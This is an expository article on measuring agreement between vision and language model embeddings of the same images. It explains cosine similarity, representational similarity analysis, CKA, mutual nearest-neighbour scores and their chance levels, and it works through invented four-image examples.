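# Comparing what vision models and language models encode about the same images

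## The question and the models being compared

Vision models and language models are neural networks that process pictures and text, respectively. Comparing what they encode about the same images means giving each picture to the vision model and a written description of it to the language model, then checking whether both models treat the same pictures as similar to each other. For example, one photograph in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015), taken from a collection of everyday scenes, has the caption "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building." The vision model receives the photograph as a grid of coloured pixels, which most current models cut into small square patches. The language model receives only the ten words, so everything it encodes about the scene must come from them and from what it has learned about buses and buildings from other text. A person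 also chose those words, following Chen and colleagues' instructions to describe the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes them on, and the last layer produces the output, such as the next word of a text. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model produces for one input at a layer the researcher chooses. The language models examined in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) produce embeddings of 1,536 to 5,120 numbers.

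The last layer is a poor choice for this comparison, even though it is the obvious one to read. Herbst and colleagues compared models layer by layer and never found the closest match at the final layers. For the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B, the closest match was between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B.

Inside the network, each patch of an image and each word (or piece of a word) has its own list of numbers. Researchers must therefore also choose how to reduce these to one list for the whole input, a step called pooling. For images, they often take the list for the class token, an extra slot that gathers information from all the patches. For text, they usually average the lists for all the words.

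With one embedding per input, the standard measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. For $u=(3,4)$ and $v=(4,3)$, the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 when $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

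Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, computed cosine similarities between pairs of COCO photographs and, separately, between their captions. A photograph of a street with red double-decker buses and one of an old city building at night had a similarity of 0.96 in DINOv3, but their captions had a similarity of 0.44 in a small text model. By contrast, two photographs of a small bird on a branch had a similarity of −0.06, while their captions had a similarity of 0.97.

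A cosine of 0.44 in one model need not mean the same thing as 0.44 in another, so comparing raw cosines across models requires some care. In the same paper, DINOv3's cosines differed from those of CLIP, another image encoder, more than three times as much as they differed from the text model's. Both image encoders take in the same pixels, so much of that difference is probably due to scale, with cosines spread over a wider range in one model than in the other.

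Researchers can compare a vision model with a language model by comparing the pattern of similarities within each one. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this to Quanta Magazine, in *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), as "measuring the similarity of similarities". Given dog, cat, wolf and jellyfish, for example, researchers check whether both models put dog closer to wolf than to cat, and whether both put jellyfish far from the rest. They can't simply take the cosine between one model's embedding and the other's, because the two lists of numbers may differ in length, and even when they don't, the seventh number in one has no connection with the seventh number in the other.

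The comparison depends on using the language model's embedding of a caption to represent the content of the image. This substitution is called the caption proxy.

### The models

The vision models compared here learn from images alone. A leading example is Meta's DINOv3 (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, *DINOv3*, 2025), which is trained by self-supervision, using a training signal that comes from the pixels, without labels or captions. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) describes how this family of models learns. The procedure makes several altered views of each image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. A "teacher" network assigns one view to a set of clusters, and a "student" network is trained to predict that assignment from a different view of the same image. Over many images, this draws the views of each image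 together in the embedding space. Nobody specifies what two different photographs must share to end up close, so the model learns this during training.

DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images, according to *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025). The previous version, DINOv2, learned from 142 million curated images, according to *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026).

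Why insist on self-supervision? Category labels are a thin form of language, and they could produce agreement with a language model all by themselves. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, found that image classifiers matched language models best, and they suspected that the categories were part of the reason. They put more weight on MAE, a model that learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. (Siméoni's team also tied DINOv3 to text in a step after the main training. The image model without that step is the one that suits this comparison.)

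Next-word predictors, such as the Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 models, are one of the two kinds of language model compared. They learn to continue text but aren't trained to produce one embedding per sentence, so *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues, 2024) excludes GPT-style models. Other studies average over the words and use the result as the sentence embedding.

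Text embedders receive further training to give texts with similar meanings similar representations. The ones that Maniparambil and colleagues used first learned to guess hidden words in a large body of text, then trained on pairs of sentences with a contrastive loss, which rewards high similarity between sentences that belong together and low similarity between sentences that don't. Newer embedders, such as NV-Embed-v2, start from a large language model. In next-word predictors, this similarity is only a by-product of training, so two captions may have different representations because of phrasing that has little to do with the scene.

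CLIP, by contrast, has an image encoder and a text encoder that were trained together on captioned images. Its contrastive loss pulls each image towards its own caption and away from other captions in a single shared space, so one can take the cosine between a picture and a sentence. Li's team reported their CLIP results separately because this training makes the two encoders agree. CLIP is most useful as a reference point for what joint training achieves.

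Agreement between separately trained models would be more surprising. Li and colleagues argue that the two kinds of model learn from independent data and have only the world in common, so any similarity must arise because both model the world. They use this argument against the view that text-only models learn the form of language without any connection to what it is about. The argument seems a little too strong. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and much of both ends up on the internet, so shared habits of selection could account for some of the agreement.

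### What "different content" can mean

A vision model may put two photographs close together while a language model puts their captions far apart. Saying that the models therefore encode different content could mean any of three things.

The language model's input may have lacked the information. Gideoni and colleagues give the example of a picture filled with a single colour and captioned "green". The caption doesn't specify the shade, so no improvement to the language model could recover it. The caption of the bus likewise leaves out the bus's colour. A language model may make a good guess about what colour buses tend to be, but its guess would be the same for every photograph with that caption.

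A model may also hold the information but give it little weight. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It got both right on every test example. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance (the total spread of the embeddings) and the hard one for only about 5%. This affects any comparison based on distances, because the average squared distance between two embeddings is twice their total variance, so a feature with 5% of the variance contributes 5% of that average. Compared with networks that had learned only one of the features, this network looked very similar to the easy-feature networks and very different from the hard-feature ones, though it computed both features equally well.

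The remaining possibility is that the information is there but a particular system can't use it. Gideoni and colleagues joined a vision model to a language model through a small trained connection called an adapter. They trained the combination on pairs of images and text that left out a few concepts. The vision model could classify these concepts and the language model had the words for them, but the combined model often failed to name them. For example, it described a pizza as a large round pie with a crust. A combined model with 7 billion parameters named the missing concepts in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% when the training pairs had included them.

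A comparison of similarities measures weight directly, because a feature's weight determines how much it affects the distances. The comparison alone can't distinguish low weight from missing input, because a feature that barely changes the distances looks much like one that is absent. One control is to keep the photographs fixed, write more detailed captions and see whether the disagreement shrinks. Another is to train a simple classifier on the embeddings and check whether it can recover the feature.

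Similarities between embeddings cannot show whether a system can use the information in them. Testing that requires a task, or an intervention that alters the embedding and measures the effect on the output. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate correctly on encrypted data. The computer makes full use of the information, although the patterns in the encrypted numbers show almost no sign of it.

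### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and the opposing view

Huh, Cheung and two colleagues at MIT made the question prominent with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that neural networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only by the shadows it casts. In this analogy, images and text are shadows of the same reality, and the hypothesis is that better models recover more of that reality.

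Part of the case is informal. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger models are more likely to find a good representation if one exists, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. The rest is a derivation for an idealised world. Certain contrastive learners, given enough data, arrive at embeddings in which

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

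The left side is the similarity of two observations. The fraction measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose every event in the world has exactly one image and one description. Two images then occur together as often as their descriptions do. If a pair occurs together four times as often as chance would predict, its similarity is log 4 plus a constant in both models. The same holds for every other pair, so the two patterns of similarity must match.

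The "exactly one" assumption is the weak point, because many photographs fit the caption about the bus. Huh and colleagues say that the derivation fails when a view of the world loses information. For such cases they suggest a weaker version, in which agreement rises only to a cap set by the information the two inputs share and the capacity of each model. They leave open whether the cap matters in practice.

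Their original test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. According to Quanta Magazine, it covered five vision models and eleven language models. For each image, the researchers found the ten nearest other images in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own in the language model, then averaged the share of matches over all the images. They used the vision model's class token for each image and an average over the words for each caption (the last word alone gave no strong signal). They tried every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Stronger language models had higher alignment with the vision models. The top score was 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours in ten, where chance would give about 0.01. The paper doesn't settle whether 0.16 is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with most of the differences unexplained.

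Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that "half the community says this is obvious" and the other half finds it obviously wrong. Later papers have tested the hypothesis on more data and newer models, with mixed results. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) looks for conditions under which separately trained models provably learn the same representation.

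*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the opposing view. It borrows the term *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, such as the tick's world of warmth or the bat's world of echoes. On this view, images and text overlap in broad categories, but each modality arranges the details differently. For example, given a photograph of a car and enough other photographs to choose from, a vision model may pick another car in the same pose as the nearest neighbour, while a language model picks a caption about the same model of car in any pose, and both choices are valid.

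Alexei Efros, one of the paper's authors and a former adviser to three of the four MIT researchers, thinks the differences between models reveal more than the similarities. Isola answers that common features explain more.

Both camps expect a gap between vision and language models when captions are short, because short captions leave so much out. They disagree about what happens as captions become more detailed and models stronger. If missing information is the main obstacle, the gap should keep closing. Koepke and colleagues argue that if the two modalities organise the same information differently, agreement between them should level off well below what two vision models, or two language models, reach with each other.

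## How representational similarity analysis compares two models

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a popular way to measure agreement between vision and language models, which researchers must do to tell whether that agreement keeps rising or levels off. For each model, RSA lists the distance between the representations of every pair of images. It then correlates the two lists.

The method comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to test computational models against recordings of brain activity. To compare the two directly, they would have needed to know which unit of the model corresponds to which neuron or voxel (one of the small blocks into which a scanner divides the brain). The same problem arises when comparing two kinds of recording, two people or two species. They proposed comparing the distances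 between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. If a brain region and a model both respond similarly to two faces and very differently to a house, they agree on those three pictures by this measure, regardless of how their individual units respond.

Psychologists already called a match between two sets of relations a second-order isomorphism, a term that *The topology of representational geometry* traces to Shepard and Chipman. Comparing a vision model with a language model presents the same difficulty as comparing a brain with a model, so the method needs little change.

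### The procedure

Researchers begin with $n$ images and a caption for each. The score measures agreement on these images only, so its meaning depends on which images they choose. Two models can score well on a mixture of beaches, kitchens and trains just by distinguishing the three kinds of scene, but if every image shows a beach, a high score requires both models to represent the same beaches as similar. Researchers often choose images for practical reasons. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) applied RSA to caption embeddings and brain scans, using the 906 COCO photographs that all eight people in the scanning study had seen.

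Each model then produces one embedding per image, from a layer the researchers choose. Koepke and colleagues, for example, paired DINOv2-base with OpenLLaMA-3B, which gives a vision table with $n$ rows and 768 columns and a language table with $n$ rows and 3,200 columns. COCO has five captions for each photograph, so researchers must also choose which to use. Gideoni and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all five, which presumably reduces the effect of each caption's particular wording.

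The next step is to build a dissimilarity matrix for each model. Its entry for images $i$ and $j$ is the distance between their embeddings $x_i$ and $x_j$, most simply

$$D_{ij}=1-\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) mentions other possible distances, such as the Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance between two embeddings) and the correlation distance (1 minus the ordinary correlation between the two embeddings).

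Much of the matrix is redundant because the distance from image 1 to image 2 is also the distance from image 2 to image 1, and every image is at distance 0 from itself. This leaves $n(n-1)/2$ distinct pairs, which make up one triangle of the matrix. *MVPA 8*, a set of course slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), tells readers to correlate only one triangle and always exclude the diagonal. The diagonal is zero in every model, so including it would count as agreement values that could not have differed.

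Finally, researchers write the distinct pairs of each matrix as a list, in the same order for both models, and compute Spearman's rank correlation between the lists. They replace each distance with its rank and then correlate the ranks. If there are $m$ pairs and no ties, the score is

$$\mathrm{RSA}=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a pair's rank in one model and its rank in the other. The score is 1 if both models put the pairs in the same order, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

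### Why the models need no common coordinates

Both dissimilarity matrices have $n$ rows and $n$ columns regardless of embedding length, so the models can be compared even though one's embeddings have 768 numbers and the other's have 3,200. The only link between the models is that each row, such as row 12, must stand for the same photograph in both matrices. *Representational geometry* calls this use of dissimilarity matrices the "representational dissimilarity trick".

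Reordering the 768 numbers in every vision embedding in the same way, or rotating all the embeddings together, would not change the angle between any two embeddings, so the matrix would stay the same. This is desirable because even two training runs of the same network, from different random starting points, may put the same feature in different places.

One might worry that something important disappears along with the coordinates. Gideoni and colleagues give a reassuring result for embeddings scaled to length 1. If two models have the same cosine for every pair, there is a linear map that takes each embedding in one model to its counterpart in the other and preserves all the distances. The cosines therefore fix the arrangement of the embeddings completely, apart from its orientation. (RSA keeps only the order of the cosines, which is less.)

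RSA compares two models without fitting anything. Another method is to fit a linear map from one model's embeddings to the other's and measure how well it works. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that a good fit is not evidence that the models are similar when embeddings have at least as many numbers as there are images. With 1,000 captions and 3,200 numbers for each, a linear map will in general reproduce any 1,000 vision embeddings exactly, including random ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the map on images they did not use to fit it, but they then need more data, and the result depends on how they did the fitting.

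### A worked example with four images

The numbers in this example are invented. Image 1 shows a dog on a beach, image 2 a dog on a sofa, image 3 a horse on a beach and image 4 a cat on a sofa. Four images give six pairs. The table lists the similarity of each pair, with rank 1 for the least similar. Using distances instead would reverse both rankings and leave the correlation unchanged.

| Pair | Vision similarity | Caption similarity | Vision rank | Caption rank | $d^2$ |
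|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (both dogs) | 0.08 | 0.75 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 and 3 (both on a beach) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 (both on a sofa) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 22, so the score is 1 − (6 × 22)/(6 × 35), or 0.37, which suggests weak agreement. Almost all of the disagreement comes from the two dogs, which are the most similar pair by caption and nearly the least similar by image. Both models give high similarity to the two beach pictures and the two sofa pictures, and low similarity to the horse and the cat. When the dogs are left out and the other five pairs are ranked again, the score is 0.90.

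The example also shows why the diagonal, which holds each image's perfect similarity to itself, has to be excluded. Including those four entries would raise the score for the full set from 0.37 to 0.86.

### Why ranks are safer than raw cosines

Cosine similarities are spread more widely in some models than in others, even within one family. Koepke and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between images and their nearest neighbours in a set with one photograph from each class of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The average was 0.82 in DINOv2-base and 0.61 in DINOv2-giant, a larger version of the same model. A cosine of 0.7 would therefore be below average for a nearest neighbour in DINOv2-base but above average in DINOv2-giant.

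Suppose two language models process the captions in the four-image example. Language model A gives the caption similarities in the table. Language model B gives 0.82, 0.90, 0.84, 0.86, 0.92 and 0.80 for the same six pairs. Model B ranks the pairs in the same order as the vision model, so its RSA score is 1. But its cosines are on average 0.54 higher than the vision model's, so someone who compared the values one by one would conclude that model B and the vision model differ on nearly every pair.

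Ordinary (Pearson) correlation would remove part of this problem, because adding a constant to one list or multiplying it by a positive number does not change it. But it still measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and there is no reason to expect one model's cosines to be a straight-line function of another's. Nili and colleagues make the same point about brains and models. They prefer to assume only that a model predicts the order of the distances, so they recommend rank correlation.

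Rank correlation discards the size of the differences between similarities, so it treats the step from 0.10 to 0.15 the same as the step from 0.15 to 0.70. In the four-image example, the vision model's similarities fall into two groups, with two pairs at 0.70 or above and four at 0.15 or below. The Pearson correlation between the vision model and language model A is 0.54, higher than the rank correlation of 0.37, because it takes the gap between those groups into account. With the dog pair removed, all the remaining disagreement comes from the order of two pairs, images 1 and 4 and images 2 and 3, whose similarities differ by only 0.05 in each model.

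In real image sets, most pairs of images have little to do with each other, so much of the RSA score depends on whether two models agree about which of two unrelated pairs is less related. Koepke and colleagues found that, at least in their models, the low-variance directions that determine these near-ties carried structure that each model ordered consistently, rather than noise.

Tied distances are rare among embeddings, but a caption shared by two photographs creates many, because both photographs are then at the same distance from every other photograph in the language model. In the Wikipedia data that Koepke and colleagues used, 7.1% of captions belonged to more than one image. Nili and colleagues recommend another rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau_A$, when one of the models predicts many ties, such as a simple model that puts all pairs from different categories at the same distance.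 In their simulations, Spearman's correlation overestimated how well such models did. When there are few ties, they consider Spearman's correlation a good alternative, and it is much faster to compute.

### From four images to a thousand

A set of 1,000 images has 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs, and no single pair can then make a visible difference to the score. Suppose two models agree on the order of all $m$ pairs except one, which is the most similar pair in one model and the least similar in the other. Every other pair shifts by one place, and the formula simplifies to

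$$\mathrm{RSA}=1-\frac{6}{m+1}$$

In the six-pair example, this worst possible disagreement would lower the score to 0.14. With 499,500 pairs, it would lower the score only to 0.99999. Even an image that the two models represent completely differently affects only the 999 pairs it belongs to, which is 0.2% of the total.

Two models can therefore score 0.9 on 1,000 images even if there are thousands of pairs like the two dogs. Because the score doesn't identify these pairs, researchers have to compare the two matrices entry by entry to find them.

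The same averaging lets broad categories dominate. Nili and colleagues simulated brain responses to 92 images of animate and inanimate objects, with faces as a smaller group among the animate ones. They compared several candidate models with the simulated data. The true model matched best. The second-best model reproduced the categories, with some extra detail about the animate objects, but missed the structure within the categories. A good RSA score may therefore mean only that two models sort images into the same few groups.

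### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues introduced linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) to the study of neural networks. Let $X$ be the table of vision embeddings and $Y$ the table of language embeddings, with one row per image, and subtract from every column its own average. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula appears to compare columns with columns. Kornblith and colleagues point out, however, that the numerator is equal to another quantity: make a table of the dot products between all pairs of images in each model, multiply the two tables entry by entry, and add up the results. CKA is thus the cosine similarity between the two models' tables of dot products. It runs from 0 to 1, and it stays the same if one rotates all the embeddings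 of a model or multiplies them by a constant.

Unlike RSA, CKA gives most of its weight to the few directions along which the embeddings vary most. Koepke and colleagues show this by rewriting it as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\sum_{i,j}\hat\lambda_i\,\hat\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2$$

Here $u_i$ describes where the $n$ images lie along the vision model's $i$-th direction of variation, and $\hat\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance in that direction. The symbols $v_j$ and $\hat\mu_j$ mean the same for the language model. Because CKA multiplies the two variances, a direction with one tenth the variance of another in both models gets one hundredth of the weight. Suppose each model has one direction with variance 9 and one with variance 1. If the two large directions match perfectly and the two small ones are uncorrelated, CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99.

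CKA measures fine detail poorly. In one comparison of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA by Koepke and colleagues, the top three directions accounted for 80% of the weight. A feature that a model computes but represents with little variance, like the hard feature in the small network that Lampinen and colleagues trained, would hardly affect the score.

In the four-image example, CKA between the vision model and language model A is 0.84, far above the RSA score of 0.37. But CKA includes the diagonal, which compares each image with itself. Randomly reassigning the captions to the four images would still give a CKA of 0.60 on average, so the raw value means little for so few images. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes an unbiased version that sets the diagonal to zero and adds correction terms, so that unrelated embeddings score close to 0.

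CKA also has a nonlinear form, which replaces the dot product with a function that decreases with distance. If the function decreases quickly, only close neighbours contribute and the score reflects local structure. Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear and nonlinear forms gave similar results in most of their experiments.

### The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score

Huh and colleagues used this score for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ images closest to image $i$ in the vision model, and $N_Y(i)$ is the set of the $k$ images whose captions are closest to its own in the language model, the score is

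$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

In the four-image example with $k=1$, the vision model places the two beach pictures nearest each other and the two sofa pictures nearest each other. Language model A, given the captions, places the two dogs nearest each other, the horse nearest the dog on the beach, and the cat nearest the dog on the sofa. The models agree on the nearest neighbours of the horse and the cat, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

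For unrelated models, each of the $k$ neighbours in the first model has a chance of $k/(n-1)$ of being among the $k$ neighbours in the second. Gröger and colleagues prove that this is also the expected score. For large sets it is about $k/n$, which gives the chance level of about 0.01 in Huh and colleagues' test. With four images and $k=1$, the expected score is 1/3, so a score of 0.5 is not far above chance.

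The score depends only on which images are among each image's $k$ nearest neighbours, not on their order or distance. Two models can therefore score 1 even if they represent the relation between beaches and kitchens entirely differently, as long as each image has the same $k$ nearest neighbours in both. If one model's nearest neighbour is missing from the other model's list, the penalty is the same whether that image ranks just after the cut-off or last in the other model.

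The meaning of the score also changes with the number of images. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a set of 1,024 but 0.001% of a million, so a match in the larger set requires agreement about much finer differences. One remedy is to let $k$ grow with the number of images $n$, for instance by setting $k = n/100$. Koepke and colleagues also tried a version with a fixed radius. They used a small reference set to choose a similarity threshold for each image, collected all the images above that threshold in each model, and divided the number of images in both collections by the number in at least one.

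Before computing CKA or the neighbour score, Koepke and colleagues limit extreme values in the embeddings and scale every embedding to length 1, as Huh and colleagues did. Otherwise a few very large numbers could largely determine the dot products.

### RSA within one class

RSA over a varied image set reveals little about fine structure, because so few of the image pairs come from the same class. For example, a set with 15 photographs from each of 1,000 classes has 112,492,500 pairs, and only 105,000 of them, less than 0.1%, are within a class. Two models' similarity values for those pairs could be completely different, and the RSA score would barely change.

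Koepke and colleagues therefore also computed the rank correlation separately inside each class and averaged the results. If $D_X^{(c)}$ and $D_Y^{(c)}$ are the two models' distances between the images of class $c$, and there are $C$ classes, then

$$\mathrm{RSA}_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\rho\left(D_X^{(c)},\,D_Y^{(c)}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation over the distinct pairs. Differences between classes have no effect on this score. Two models might order all the pictures of dogs alike and all the pictures of cars alike, but disagree about whether dogs are closer to cars or to horses. To study that question on its own, Koepke and colleagues replaced each class with its average embedding and ran RSA on the averages.

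Within-class RSA requires labels, and the labels determine which differences count as fine-grained. With a class for every breed of dog, the score reflects how the models encode pose, lighting and background, whereas with a single class for all animals, it would mostly reflect how they encode species. Each class also has to be reasonably large, because 30 images give 435 pairs to rank by similarity, but two images give only one pair, which can't be ranked.

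### The gap between raw cosines

Gideoni and colleagues compare the cosines themselves. Let $f$ be the vision model and $g$ the language model, both with embeddings of length 1, so that a dot product is a cosine. The root-mean-square gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)\cdot f(y)-g(x)\cdot g(y)\right)^2\right]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pairs of items $x$ and $y$, and the language model receives the captions. A gap of 0 means identical cosines throughout, which is the condition for the distance-preserving map described earlier. That is why Gideoni and colleagues chose this measure.

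Squaring makes the gap sensitive to large individual differences. In the four-image example, the gap between the vision model and language model A is 0.29, but it falls to 0.11 without the pair of dog images, because that pair accounts for 89% of the sum of squares.

The gap does not account for differences in scale. Its square is the square of the average difference plus the variance of the differences, so a constant offset between two models raises the gap even when both rank the image pairs in the same order. Language model B ranks the pairs in the same order as the vision model but has a gap of 0.61 from it, and the offset makes up four fifths of the squared gap.

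The scale of the cosines is probably also why DINOv3 was further from CLIP's image encoder (a gap of about 0.55) than from a text embedder (about 0.17). Gideoni and colleagues conclude that vision and language have very different similarity structures, because the gap was only 0.05 between two small text embedders and slightly larger between two sizes of DINOv3. But each of those pairs came from a single model family, and models in the same family are likely to produce cosines on a similar scale as well as rank image pairs in a similar order. It is therefore hard to tell from these numbers how much of the gap between vision and language comes from a different arrangement of the images and how much from a different spread of cosines.

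### How two measures can rank the same models differently

The measures already conflict for the two invented language models. Each row of the table compares one of them with the vision model. A smaller gap means closer agreement, as does a higher score on any of the other three measures.

| Language model | RSA | Linear CKA | Mutual neighbours, $k=1$ | Cosine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
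| B | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

By the cosine gap, A is the better match for the vision model. By everything else, B is.

RSA and the neighbour score can also conflict. Suppose a vision model ranks the 15 possible pairs of six pictures, three of beaches and three of kitchens, from most to least similar. The order is beaches 1 and 2, kitchens 1 and 2, beaches 1 and 3, kitchens 1 and 3, beaches 2 and 3, kitchens 2 and 3, and then the nine pairs of a beach with a kitchen.

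Language model C has almost the same order, except that the pair of beaches 1 and 2 swaps places with the pair of beaches 2 and 3, and the pair of kitchens 1 and 2 swaps places with the pair of kitchens 2 and 3. Its RSA score is 0.89. But the swaps give every picture a different nearest neighbour, so the model's neighbour score with $k=1$ is 0.

Language model D keeps the first four pairs in place and reverses the order of the other eleven, which makes beaches 2 and 3 the least similar pair. Its RSA score is only 0.21, but every picture keeps its nearest neighbour, so the neighbour score is 1.

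So C is much closer to the vision model by RSA, and D is much closer by nearest neighbours. Both results are valid, since C separates beaches from kitchens exactly as the vision model does but differs on which beaches are most alike, while D matches the nearest neighbours but not the larger layout. Changing $k$ can also reverse the result. With $k=2$, C scores 1, because the two nearest neighbours of every beach are again the other two beaches, and D drops to 0.67.

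Koepke and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in real models. They compared DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA on a dataset with 12 computer-generated pictures for each text prompt, starting with one picture per prompt and then adding more. The neighbour score with $k=10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012. On the same embeddings, RSA stayed between 0.56 and 0.59 and CKA between 0.63 and 0.66.

The models stayed the same, and so did their broad agreement about which pictures were alike. As more pictures were added, each picture's nearest neighbours in DINOv2 were increasingly other pictures made from the same prompt. On the language side, each prompt counted only once, so its neighbours had to be other prompts. This counts as disagreement in the neighbour score, even though a picture's closest match in DINOv2 may show exactly what the prompt describes.

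## When a similarity score means something

A raw similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated models and closely matched models would score on the same images. A CKA of 0.60 is no better than chance in the four-image example, while Huh and colleagues' best neighbour score, 0.16, is about 16 times the chance level.

Chance levels can also change with model size. This complicates tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because better models are usually larger and might score higher for that reason alone.

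### Wide embeddings and many layers

Suppose that two models produce random numbers that have nothing to do with each other. Any column of one table of embeddings will still correlate slightly with any column of the other by accident. Gröger and colleagues work out how much these accidents add up to. If $C$ is the table of covariances between the columns of the two models, whose widths (numbers per embedding) are $d_x$ and $d_y$, and every column has variance 1, then

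$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C\|_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

The square of each accidental covariance averages only $1/(n-1)$, but the numerator of CKA adds up all $d_x d_y$ of these squares. The denominator grows more slowly, so CKA has a chance level of order $d/n$. For random embeddings of equal width that vary equally in all directions, the chance level is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 images, that is 0.09 for embeddings of 100 numbers, 0.50 for 1,000 and 0.80 for 4,000.

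Real embeddings vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance level is probably lower than this, but it still rises with width. Gröger and colleagues compared models that differed only in width, within the DINOv2 family and within one other. On the same 1,024 images, the CKA that mismatched pairings could reach rose with the two models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

CKA's inflation comes largely from the diagonal of each model's table of dot products, where each image is compared with itself. Random embeddings with thousands of numbers are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the rest of the table is close to zero and any two such tables look alike. RSA leaves the diagonal out, and in the same paper's simulations its score for unrelated data stayed near zero at every width. Width doesn't inflate the neighbour score either, because that score's chance level does not depend on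 width. CKA stays inflated even when two models partly agree. Gröger and colleagues prove, for a simple case with a shared signal, that if the number of images stays fixed while the embeddings get wider, CKA approaches 1 however weak the signal is.

Choosing among many layers can also inflate a similarity score. Researchers seldom know in advance which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and models with 24 and 32 layers have 768. If the scores of unrelated layers varied independently around their average, the best of 144 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above that average, and the best of 768 about 3.2.

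That growth is slow, and because neighbouring layers resemble each other, the real number of independent tries is smaller. For CKA, I expect width to matter more than depth in most comparisons. But picking the best layers inflates every measure, including RSA.

### Calibrating a score by shuffling captions

The remedy proposed by Gröger and colleagues is to measure the chance level directly, using the same models and the same images:

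1. Compute the score for the correct pairing of images and captions, $s_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Put the caption embeddings in a random order, so that images get the wrong captions, and compute the score again. Do this $K$ times. (They used 200 to 500 shuffles.)
3. Sort all $K+1$ scores, including the observed one, from lowest to highest. The threshold $\tau$ is the score at position $(1-\alpha)(K+1)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms, usually 0.05.
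4. Compute the p-value, which is the share of all $K+1$ scores that are at least as high as the observed one.
5. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1.

For a measure with a maximum of 1, the last two steps are

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled scores}\ge s_{\text{obs}}\}}{K+1},\qquad s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right)$$

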